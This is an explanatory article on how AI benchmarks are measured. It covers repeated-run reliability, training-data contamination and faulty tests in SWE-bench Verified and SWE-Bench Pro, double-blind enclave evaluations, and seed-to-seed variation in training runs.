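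A tester who can make only a fixed number of runs will often get a more precise score by adding new questions than by repeating old ones. In Miller's example, the standard error is 3.3 points with 600 runs spread over 100 questions, and 2.0 points with one run on each of 600 questions. But good questions take people time to write, and a tester can't tell from one run per question whether a model is consistent. Running the model at temperature zero would also hide inconsistency, because pass@k and pass^k would be almost equal.

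### How far the scores apply to ordinary use

*Humanity's First Exam* includes only prompts that some model had failed, so, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, its scores don't measure how often models fail everyday easy questions. Suppose a model fails ten of 1,000 ordinary prompts, or 1%. If a filter keeps those ten and 90 that only other models failed, the model's failure rate rises to 10%.

The filter still let in prompts that models usually get right. Five models ran each seed four times, so even if each run had a 99% chance of success, at least one of the 20 would fail 18% of the time. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so their own mistakes did not determine which prompts were collected. But they probably share some weaknesses with older models from the same companies. The last step also made the test a little harder, because when the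 audit had not flagged any variant in a family, the team cut the one that models solved most often.

Choosing prompts because models fail them can also bring in faulty questions, as in the physics benchmarks. The audit removed 115 of the 251 families whose seeds people had already solved. Some faults may remain, especially in the variants, which the four human solvers never tried. Claude Fable 5.2 checked the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% as possibly correct. A few faulty prompts would affect the best models' scores most. If five families each contained one prompt with a wrong reference answer, even a perfect model could score no more than about 96% on family pass^4.

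The benchmark also provides little evidence that people are more reliable than the best models. On the final seeds, individual people answered correctly 90.8% of the time, while the top 12 models all scored above 91% on the full set of prompts. The human figure is also inflated, because the team had removed the seeds that people found hardest. If people's mistakes were spread evenly, a person would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes may be concentrated on certain questions too, but the benchmark can't show this because people weren't asked the same question repeatedly.

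The selection does not explain away the failures that new models repeat. Leading models keep failing some simple visual tasks that most people can solve, however common or rare those tasks are among ordinary questions. Anyone who relies on a model to count items in photographs has reason to test it on their own photographs and check whether a second attempt corrects a mistake or repeats it.

Six runs per prompt are usually too few to reveal a rare failure. A model that fails a prompt once in 1,000 attempts will pass all six runs 99.4% of the time, but a company that sends that prompt 10,000 times a day would see about ten failures a day.

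## A coding benchmark whose answers were in the training data

Repeated runs show how consistently a model solves a task, but not whether it worked out the solution or remembered it from training. This is a particular problem for benchmarks made from public material. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard measure of how well language models fix software, consists of 500 real bugs whose fixes were already public when OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it.

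### Real faults and hidden tests

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, draws on 12 open-source Python projects, whose code anyone can read. When a user reports a fault in one on GitHub, a programmer proposes a change to the code, called a patch, along with tests for it. SWE-bench gives a model the user's report and the code from before the repair, and the model must write a patch.

Two sets of tests then grade the model's patch, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after the original fix, so it catches patches that break something else. The model isn't shown the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

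Program tests are useful for grading free-form output because any patch that works can pass, however it is written. But these tests can also fail working patches, because the programmers wrote them to check their own fix. In one task, a user reports that a program ignores a setting called "copy". To pass the tests, a patch must produce a warning with the exact wording the programmers chose in a discussion that the model has no access to.

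To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI excluded it if any of them raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 539 or so for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. OpenAI warned even then that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

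### How the answers get into training data

A model can learn the answers to a bug-fixing benchmark without seeing the benchmark itself. Once a project accepts a patch, the repaired code becomes part of the project, and anyone who later copies the project for training copies the answer too. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) searched The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, for material from six bug-fixing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The collection contained over 85% of the benchmarks' projects and about 70% of their patches.

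Developers can search their training data for test questions, but the search is imperfect. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes software that finds any run of eight tokens a document shares with a benchmark question, extends the match as far as it goes, and removes the document. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. Even such a low rate can cover a whole benchmark, since in a collection of ten million documents it would amount to 2,600, or about five for each of 500 tasks. The developers acknowledge that the search misses paraphrased or translated questions.

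*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that several published cleaning methods removed few reworded duplicates. It also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic in a training set for the Olmo models, whose developers had reported a score on that benchmark. A company's assurance that its data is clean is therefore weak evidence, even if the company is sincere.

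### Asking models what they remember

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own model. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. One task came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests for that task require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included the suggestion that Django may have added such a setting around version 4.1, which is correct.

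OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 received the task's identification number, description, original patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized, and could change its approach after each reply. A model judge rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

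In the clearest example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the number of a Django task. It described a fault that let usernames end with an invisible line break and wrote out the fix, including the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged. These details can't be worked out from a task number, so the model's training data must have included the material or something very close to it.

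The GPT-5.2 example is less clear-cut. The model was given a task number and part of the description, and it wrote the two lines of code that Django's programmers had added, which stop a login attempt if the username or password is missing. GPT-5.2 called its version approximate, while OpenAI describes it as the exact original patch. The two lines do match, but GPT-5.2 put them before the program has finished looking for the username, where they would turn away some legitimate users.

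Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code from Astropy, a set of tools for astronomers, and the programmers' comment above them. The repair deleted these lines, so they are still in the files given to any model that attempts the task, and GPT-5's question had already described the change. The reply shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy's code, but it is weaker evidence that Claude knew the answer to the task.

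A probe like this can prove that a model has seen particular text, but it can't measure how much this raised the model's score, because a model that memorised a fix might have worked it out anyway. OpenAI published examples from each model but not the number of tasks each had memorised.

A model's failure to recite a patch does not show that the task is uncontaminated either. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can remember the idea behind a repair but write it differently. A model can also produce something close to the original patch without having seen it, if the user's report makes the solution obvious. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another coding benchmark, compared models' successful patches with the original ones and found little resemblance. The paper takes this as a sign that the models were not simply copying, but notes that it does not rule out contamination.

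Comparing benchmark tasks with similar material from elsewhere helps to separate memory from inference. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models identified the locations of files in SWE-bench projects up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from outside the benchmark. The 76% is therefore much weaker evidence of memorisation than it would seem on its own.

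### How much contamination raised scores

Wu and colleagues estimated the effect on scores without asking models to recite patches. They gave each model the beginnings of code snippets from a project and counted how often it correctly supplied a rare word that the context did not reveal. They took many correct words as a sign that the project was in the training data. If the repaired code was also still in the project when the model's training data ended, they classed the task as contaminated. On three models with known training data, this method wrongly flagged no more than about 10% of clean tasks.

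Removing the contaminated tasks lowered the scores of the ten best systems on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% in relative terms, which would reduce a score of 80% to about 71%. The drop was below 10% on repairs that would take an engineer less than an hour, and above 20% on those that would take one to four hours.

The drop also shrank, from 42.5% for models released in 2023 to 5.2% for those released in 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models are better at solving unfamiliar problems, but OpenAI argues that scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training.

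The shrinking drop is compatible with both views. Wu and colleagues looked for the repaired code in the projects, but SWE-bench itself has been public since late 2023, as *SWE-rebench* (2025) notes. If a newer model's training data included a copy of the benchmark, it also included the answers to the supposedly clean tasks, so removing the other tasks would hardly change the model's score. The two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty, because the clean ones mostly involve code that programmers later rewrote or removed. Retraining a model without the leaked material would be a better test, but few can afford it.

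### Tests that reject working code

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flawed tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

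The 59.4% figure is the share of broken tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model, o3, struggled with them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. o3 reliably passed those tasks, so their tests probably do not reject correct patches, but some may accept incorrect ones.

In about 49 of the 82 flawed tasks, the tests required details of the original repair that a correct patch does not need. One example comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user asked for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code that specify what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who added this feature wrote a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name, but the user's request doesn't include that name. If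 a model writes a function that does the same job but calls it `read_type_hint`, the test file crashes before checking any diagrams, and the model fails.

In about 26 other tasks, the tests covered things the description left out. For example, one patch to SymPy, a mathematics program, had repaired three faults. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three, and models often repaired the described fault and failed on the other two. The remaining seven or so tasks had other problems.

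If nobody could fairly solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of it. The physics benchmarks with wrong answer keys had a similar ceiling. On the coding tasks, however, a contaminated model can score above it. Contamination helps most on the tasks with the worst tests, because a model trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name `get_annotation`, which a better programmer who has never seen the fix would have to guess.

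### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks in three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Source of the code | Access to the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source projects | Private |
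| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects bought from start-ups | Private |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. They also tried to make the tests fair by having people rewrite the descriptions, list the requirements that the tests check, and name any functions that the tests call.

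The licences did not keep all the code out of training data. When OpenAI ran its probe on SWE-Bench Pro, it found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and no model reproduced a complete patch. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's score on the public set with a warning about memorisation.

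Models did much worse on the commercial set. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Contamination of the public set could explain some of the gap, but Deng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of company code. Nobody can check which explanation is right without seeing the commercial tasks, which are private.

On the public set, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models account for only part of that rise, because scores also depend on the software that connects the model to the code and on limits such as the number of steps allowed. Deng and colleagues had measured 43.6% with a model available in September 2025, when the benchmark came out.

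### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had made five months earlier. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the task descriptions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

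Many of the faults, such as tests that require unstated details, had already appeared in SWE-bench Verified. Some task descriptions were misleading. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that a program passes only if it wrongly reports that 3 is in the list 5, 3.14159, 4.

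Other tests were too lenient and let incomplete repairs pass. This helps to explain how a model could score 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, on a benchmark where about 30% of the tasks are broken. The lower count of 200 broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. The agent review found lenient tests in about 30 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 tasks with other faults, either by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the original repair.

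The start-up Datacurve had a stake in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro because it was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model set-ups attempt every task three times. A model then judged whether each patch worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve's own page gives 8% and 25% for SWE-Bench Pro.

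Datacurve's audit supports OpenAI's finding that many tests are faulty, but its percentages are rough. The 900 attempts covered only 30 tasks, and if each test passed either all correct patches or none, the margin of error on the 24% figure would be about 15 percentage points. The figure also can't apply to every model, because a perfect model would then score only 76%, less than the best model scored. Datacurve describes SWE-Bench Pro tasks as single-file changes, whereas Deng and colleagues report an average of 4.1 files.

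### Fresh questions and private ones

A model can't have trained on a question that didn't exist when its training data was collected, so *SWE-rebench* automatically collects new tasks from GitHub. Its first benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 projects. Automation makes it practical to keep replacing old questions, but tests collected this way can have the same faults as SWE-bench's tests, which OpenAI needed 93 developers to screen.

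DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks, each with a hand-written test that checks what the program does rather than how the code is written. The solutions were never added to the original projects, so copies of those projects in training data don't contain them. Writing tasks from scratch takes much more work per task, which may be why DeepSWE is less than a quarter the size of SWE-bench Verified.

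When a benchmark's questions are new, its authors can publish everything and let outsiders look for mistakes. But the next generation of models may be trained on the published questions. The authors then have to write new ones, and a later model's score on those is not directly comparable with an earlier model's score on the old ones.

Private questions stay useful longer, but outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI could count the faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro's public set because it could read the tasks, the tests and the original fixes. The private commercial set may have just as many. The problem is worse when a company keeps a benchmark to itself and uses it to advertise its own model. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI did not disclose what the tasks were or how they were checked.

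Keeping the tasks private does not always keep the answers private. SWE-Bench Pro's held-out set comes from open-source projects, so models may have trained on the repaired code even though nobody has published the tasks. Only the benchmark's commercial set keeps both the tasks and the repaired code private.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Private questions can also leak when someone uses them to test a model. A company that won't release its model's weights runs the model on its own servers, so the tester has to send the questions there. A contract can forbid the company from keeping them, but the tester can't verify that it complies, and the questions could end up in training data by accident. The company could instead give the tester its weights, but those are worth a great deal to competitors.

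On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which neither the company nor the evaluators had to hand anything over. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model by two outside organisations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used prompts of its own. The evaluators could not see the model's weights. OpenMined, the non-profit that made the software for the pilot, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

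The tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties who don't trust each other can share one. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The enclave uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and any change to the software would change the fingerprint. Each side checks the fingerprint before sending anything. Google then sends the weights and the evaluator sends the prompts, both encrypted. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

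Google also wanted to hide some of the code that runs the model, but hidden code could copy the evaluator's prompts and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting hidden code use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. This would have taken too much engineering work in the pilot, so some of Google's code remained uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted.

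Both sides must trust the chip makers, in this case Intel and NVIDIA, and the software inside the enclave. That software can have serious flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that a security review of another enclave system found 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have been able to bypass its privacy protections.

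They must also trust the cloud provider not to collude with a chip maker. In the pilot, the cloud provider was Google, whose services also signed and verified the report containing the fingerprint. The evaluators therefore relied partly on Google to protect their prompts from Google, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in the company. The arrangement still protects evaluators better than a contract alone, since someone at Google would have to defeat the encryption or exploit the uninspected code to read the prompts, instead of looking at a log.

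The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. The legal agreements and code reviews took more effort. The pilot used a small model that fits on one chip, and the team has not yet extended the method to the large groups of chips that leading models need.

The main drawback of double-blind testing is that the public can see neither the questions nor the model. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in detail but give no scores. OpenAI looked for faulty tests in both coding benchmarks, but a developer that gets a bad result in a double-blind test can't do this, so the evaluator has to find its own mistakes. Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed and how they checked for leaks. An evaluator could publish such a record without revealing any questions, although readers would have to trust that it was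 accurate.

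## Repeating a training run to measure chance

Even retraining a model without leaked questions would not show for certain how much they had raised its score, because two models trained with the same recipe also score differently. A gap between one contaminated model and one clean one could therefore be due to chance. The same problem affects any claim that a training method works, such as a cleaner dataset or a new network design. Measuring how large a difference chance can produce requires training the same model several times.

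Chance enters training mainly through the network's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees the training text. As in text generation, a seed fixes these random choices. Changing only the seed produces another model from the same recipe.

Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore this variation, because they can test both and use the ordinary standard error. It matters when they want to know why one model is better. If a company changes its training data and its next model scores two points higher, the new model may well be better, but changing only the random seed might have raised the score just as much.

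Companies usually train their largest models only once. A leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so training ten copies could cost billions, even without repeating some of the development work. The first stage of training alone often uses tens of trillions of tokens (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*). Most of what researchers know about chance in training therefore comes from much smaller models.

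### Twenty copies of one small model

In *Signal and Noise* (August 2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI looked for a way to measure this variation that needed less computing. They trained 20 models with a billion weights each. Ten runs differed only in their starting weights and ten only in the order of the data. Training all 20 took 23,000 GPU hours, or about 1,150 per model. The team also tested about 3,200 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

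Scores also fluctuate within a single run. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of a billion-weight model varied by 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints. To test whether this late fluctuation could stand in for the variation between runs, the team measured both on many benchmarks. It compared them using R², which is 1 if a straight line perfectly predicts one quantity from the other and 0 if it predicts nothing.

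The late fluctuation had an R² of 0.82 with the variation from starting weights, 0.86 with the variation from data order, and 0.95 with the fluctuation over a whole training run. The benchmarks on which a model's score fluctuates most near the end of training are therefore mostly the ones on which separate runs differ most. Developers save checkpoints anyway, so measuring the late fluctuation requires no extra training.

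R² can be high even when the two kinds of variation differ in size. If separate runs always differed by exactly twice as much as late checkpoints, R² would be 1. The team also averaged the last 20 checkpoints of each run before comparing runs. Late fluctuation is therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but it can't be used as an error bar when comparing two training methods.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, improves the training that follows. They called a gain stable if its average over the later checkpoints was larger than its standard deviation across them. But lucky starting weights may help a run at all its later checkpoints, in which case the standard deviation would not reflect that luck. They repeated only one comparison with three seeds, using models with 3 billion weights. Better evidence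 is that the warm-up produced a gain of at least 0.6 points in nine of 12 combinations of model size and training data.

### Signal and noise

A noisy benchmark can still be useful if the models it compares are far apart. Heineman and colleagues therefore measure two things. Signal is how widely a benchmark spreads out a group of models that used similar amounts of computing:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

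Noise is how much one model's score fluctuates at the end of its training:

noise = standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores / their average

The signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second.

Suppose a developer trains five small models on different datasets, and they score 40, 42, 44, 46 and 48. The signal is 8/44, or 0.18. The last five checkpoints of the middle model score 43, 44, 45, 44 and 44. These scores have a standard deviation of 0.71, so the noise is 0.71/44, or 0.016. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 11.

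On another benchmark, the five models get the same scores as before, but the middle model's last five checkpoints score 40, 48, 44, 42 and 46. The standard deviation is now 3.2, the noise is 0.072 and the ratio is only 2.5. A two-point lead on this benchmark means little, because stopping training slightly earlier or later could reverse it.

### Choosing for a large model with small ones

Developers test ideas on small models because they cannot try every idea at full size. To choose between two datasets, they might train a small model on each, then train the large model on the dataset that produced the better small one. This works only if that dataset would also produce the better large model.

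Decision accuracy measures how often that happens:

decision accuracy = pairs in the same order at both sizes / all pairs

Heineman and colleagues used models from an earlier project that had trained each model size on 25 datasets. The small models had between 60 million and 750 million weights, and the large ones had a billion. Twenty-five datasets make 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 80% means that the small models put 240 pairs in the right order, compared with about 150 expected by chance.

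Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio had higher decision accuracy, with an R² of 0.626. Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors. This R² may be slightly too high, because the team tried more than 20 measures of the spread between models and chose the one that predicted best. An appendix gives a lower R², 0.569, for the same measure. But a similar measure of spread did almost as well, so the result does not depend on that one choice.

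The method failed on mathematics. Models with 150 million weights predicted the order of the billion-weight models 93% of the time on ARC Easy, another set of science questions, but only 46% of the time on GSM8K and 51% on Minerva MATH. Such small models can hardly solve these problems, so the differences between their scores are mostly luck.

One remedy is to measure how likely the model thought the correct answer was, even if it gave a wrong one:

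bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

Suppose the correct answer is four bytes long. A model that gives it a probability of 1 in 256 (8 bits) scores 2 bits per byte, and one that gives it a probability of 1 in 65,536 (16 bits) scores 4. Both would almost certainly fail the question, but the first is closer to solving it. With this measure, decision accuracy rose to 77% on GSM8K and 90% on Minerva MATH. Because decision accuracy uses the same measure for small and large models, these figures show how well small models predict which large model will give the correct answers a higher probability, which is not quite the same as which will solve more problems.

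Averaging several late checkpoints gave a smaller improvement, raising decision accuracy on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Dropping noisy subjects also helped on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ten of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. Wrong reference answers may therefore make it harder to choose a training method as well as to score a finished model.

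Reducing noise cannot help if the best method for a small model is not the best for a large one. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of cleaning web text for training. It scored models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. With 400 million weights, a model trained on text cleaned with the FineWeb rules scored 0.147, compared with 0.126 for the RefinedWeb rules. With 1.4 billion weights, the order reversed, and RefinedWeb scored 0.253 to FineWeb's 0.230.

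Chance probably doesn't explain this reversal. The gap at the smaller size was about five times the standard deviation the team measured between repeated runs on two other datasets. The stricter FineWeb rules left only 5.2 billion distinct tokens, compared with 7.0 billion for RefinedWeb, so the larger model's training repeated the FineWeb text more often. That repetition may have cancelled out FineWeb's real advantage at the smaller size.

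### Estimates from a tenth of a point to four points

Researchers who have repeated training runs report very different amounts of variation. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new versions of Pythia models, whose weights and training data are public. They used nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Including the originals, there were ten runs per size. Accuracy was mostly consistent across runs, except in two of the ten at the largest size, where prediction error had jumped suddenly during training.

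The models' individual answers were much less consistent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.5 between runs. If a test has four options per question and the models choose each equally often, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

Disagreement about individual questions can move a score even if neither model is better overall. Suppose that on a quarter of the questions in a 1,000-question test, one run is right and the other is wrong. If the questions behave independently, the standard deviation of a run's score is

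√(0.25 / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

A longer test should reduce this variation, but only if its questions are independent of one another. Heineman and colleagues found that 300 questions from ARC Easy gave a steadier score during training than a machine-written benchmark of about 30,000 questions.

Allen-Zhu (2025) estimates in *Physics of Language Models* that benchmark scores for models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, can differ by two to four percentage points just because of the models' starting weights or data order. Across eight seeds, scores varied strongly on many benchmarks but were relatively stable on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage. Allen-Zhu concludes that a two-point gain from a new network design is often luck at this scale.

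Allen-Zhu's solution is to compare designs on artificial tasks that isolate one skill, such as following a chain of links for several steps. Small models can learn these tasks, and the differences between designs are much clearer on them. The results might not carry over to ordinary language, but early tests on models with up to 8 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens closely matched the findings from the smaller models.

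Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found far less variation. They reported that showing a model the web address of each training document raised its average score on ten tasks from 55.7% to 56.7%. They trained each version once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of training three times for the model without web addresses, using different text each time. The three average scores were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. A full run of this 1.6-billion-weight model took 1,536 GPU hours, so each repeat of the last tenth took about 154.

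### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers describe variation. If Allen-Zhu's two to four points are the gap between the best and worst of eight runs, the standard deviation is only about 0.7 to 1.4 points, because that gap averages 2.85 standard deviations for eight draws from a bell curve. Gao and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.9 points on single tasks, which is not much lower.

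Averaging over tasks explains most of the remaining difference. A typical task in the experiment by Gao and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If ten tasks vary independently, lucky results on some tend to cancel unlucky results on others, so the average should have a standard deviation of 0.5/√10, or 0.16 points, compared with the measured 0.1.

The three models shared the same weights at the 90% mark, so their differences don't come from the starting weights or the order of the earlier text. By then, the training software was also making much smaller adjustments to the weights than at its peak, so the last tenth of training could do less to make the models differ.

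Holding only the starting weights or only the data order fixed reduces variation much less. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment on models with 300 million weights, using five runs per condition. The standard deviation of their prediction error was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources added independent variation, changing both should have given √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. Apparently either change alone can make two runs diverge, much as one different token can alter the rest of an answer.

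The 0.1-point figure is therefore too small to use for judging whether the one-point gain from web addresses is due to chance. A stronger argument for the method is that it improved scores in all six comparisons Gao and colleagues made across four model sizes and three sources of text, though the gain ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 points. If the method had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, all six would favour it one time in 64. Repeating an experiment under different conditions takes no more computing than repeating it with new seeds, and it also tests whether the result holds more widely.

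### A run that failed

The largest variation comes from fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples for a finished model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek. The model has 36 billion weights, but they trained only a small set of added ones. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a test of 1,000 questions.

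The best and worst runs differed by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training recipe the researchers had measured. This invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. For example, they had chosen training examples for the quality of the reasoning in them, but a model trained on randomly chosen examples scored only half a point lower.

They describe training noise as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points for a test of this size. They seem to be comparing that margin with the 7.7-point range. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between the runs, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times as large. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation. The 95% interval for its true value is 2.3 to 27.7 points, which is entirely above the 1.7-point standard error.

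Almost all of the drop came from the logic part of the test, where the weak run scored 35.6%, compared with 56.2% for the first run. The overall score averages mathematics, common sense and logic. If the three parts count equally, the lower logic score reduces the overall score by 6.9 points, out of a total difference of 7.5. In an average over 30 tasks, the same drop in one task would lower the score by only 0.7 points. The weak run also left out the required final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other runs, so the format of its answers may explain part of its low score.

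Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that most runs are similar and a few go badly wrong. The two outliers among the ten largest PolyPythias models fit this pattern. A standard deviation describes such a pattern poorly, and a handful of repeats can easily include no failed runs. If one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

The number of runs needed to detect a real difference between two methods grows quickly as the difference shrinks:

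runs per method ≈ 2 × (3.24 × standard deviation / difference)²

The value 3.24 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 6.3-point difference requires about 11 runs of each method, and detecting a 3.2-point difference requires about 40. The researchers could not afford either number of runs. One finding about their training recipe still held because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

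The three Greek models differed little in other ways. All of them consistently reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning traces were 132, 148 and 152 words long. An experiment can be too noisy to show whether a method improves accuracy and still show clearly that it changes how a model behaves.

### What small models cannot settle

Researchers commonly measure seed variation at the smallest model size and train the larger models once. Yu and colleagues did this when they compared their own cleaning method with a rival called UltraX, using five runs of a 400-million-weight model for each method. Their method averaged 0.154 and UltraX averaged 0.142. The worst run with their method beat the best run with UltraX, which is convincing evidence that their method outperforms UltraX at that size.

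At 2.8 billion weights, their method beat its closest rival by 0.012, with one run each. If runs varied as much at this size as they did at the smaller one, that lead would be about 2.2 times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs, which would be fairly good evidence that the method is better. But nobody measured the variation at this size. Five runs of each method would have taken 7,400 GPU hours, half as much as the whole project used, compared with 260 hours at the smallest size.

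Van der Wal and colleagues mention a 2024 project that trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes nearly 50 times as much text. Results from smaller runs do not show whether separately trained copies of such a model would differ more or less from each other. More text and more weights might smooth out small differences, but a larger run might also be more prone to sudden failures. The only outliers in PolyPythias were two runs at the largest size, which are too few to establish a trend.

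A benchmark's usefulness also changes with model size. Heineman and colleagues found that HellaSwag's signal-to-noise ratio fell from about 40 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 8 for models with 32 billion, as the models' scores drew closer together. On Minerva MATH, the ratio rose from 2.3 to 10. The checkpoint measure can track these changes, but the team compared it with separate training runs only for models with a billion weights. Leading models also go through extensive later training, which the Greek experiment suggests can add variation of its own.

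### The cost of testing

Testing a leading model takes far less computing than training it, but the total across many models and benchmarks can be large. Heineman and colleagues used 94,000 GPU hours to evaluate 465 models on 30 benchmarks, about four times as many as they used to train their 20 models. Testing agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, takes especially large amounts of computing because the model must process more text at every step.

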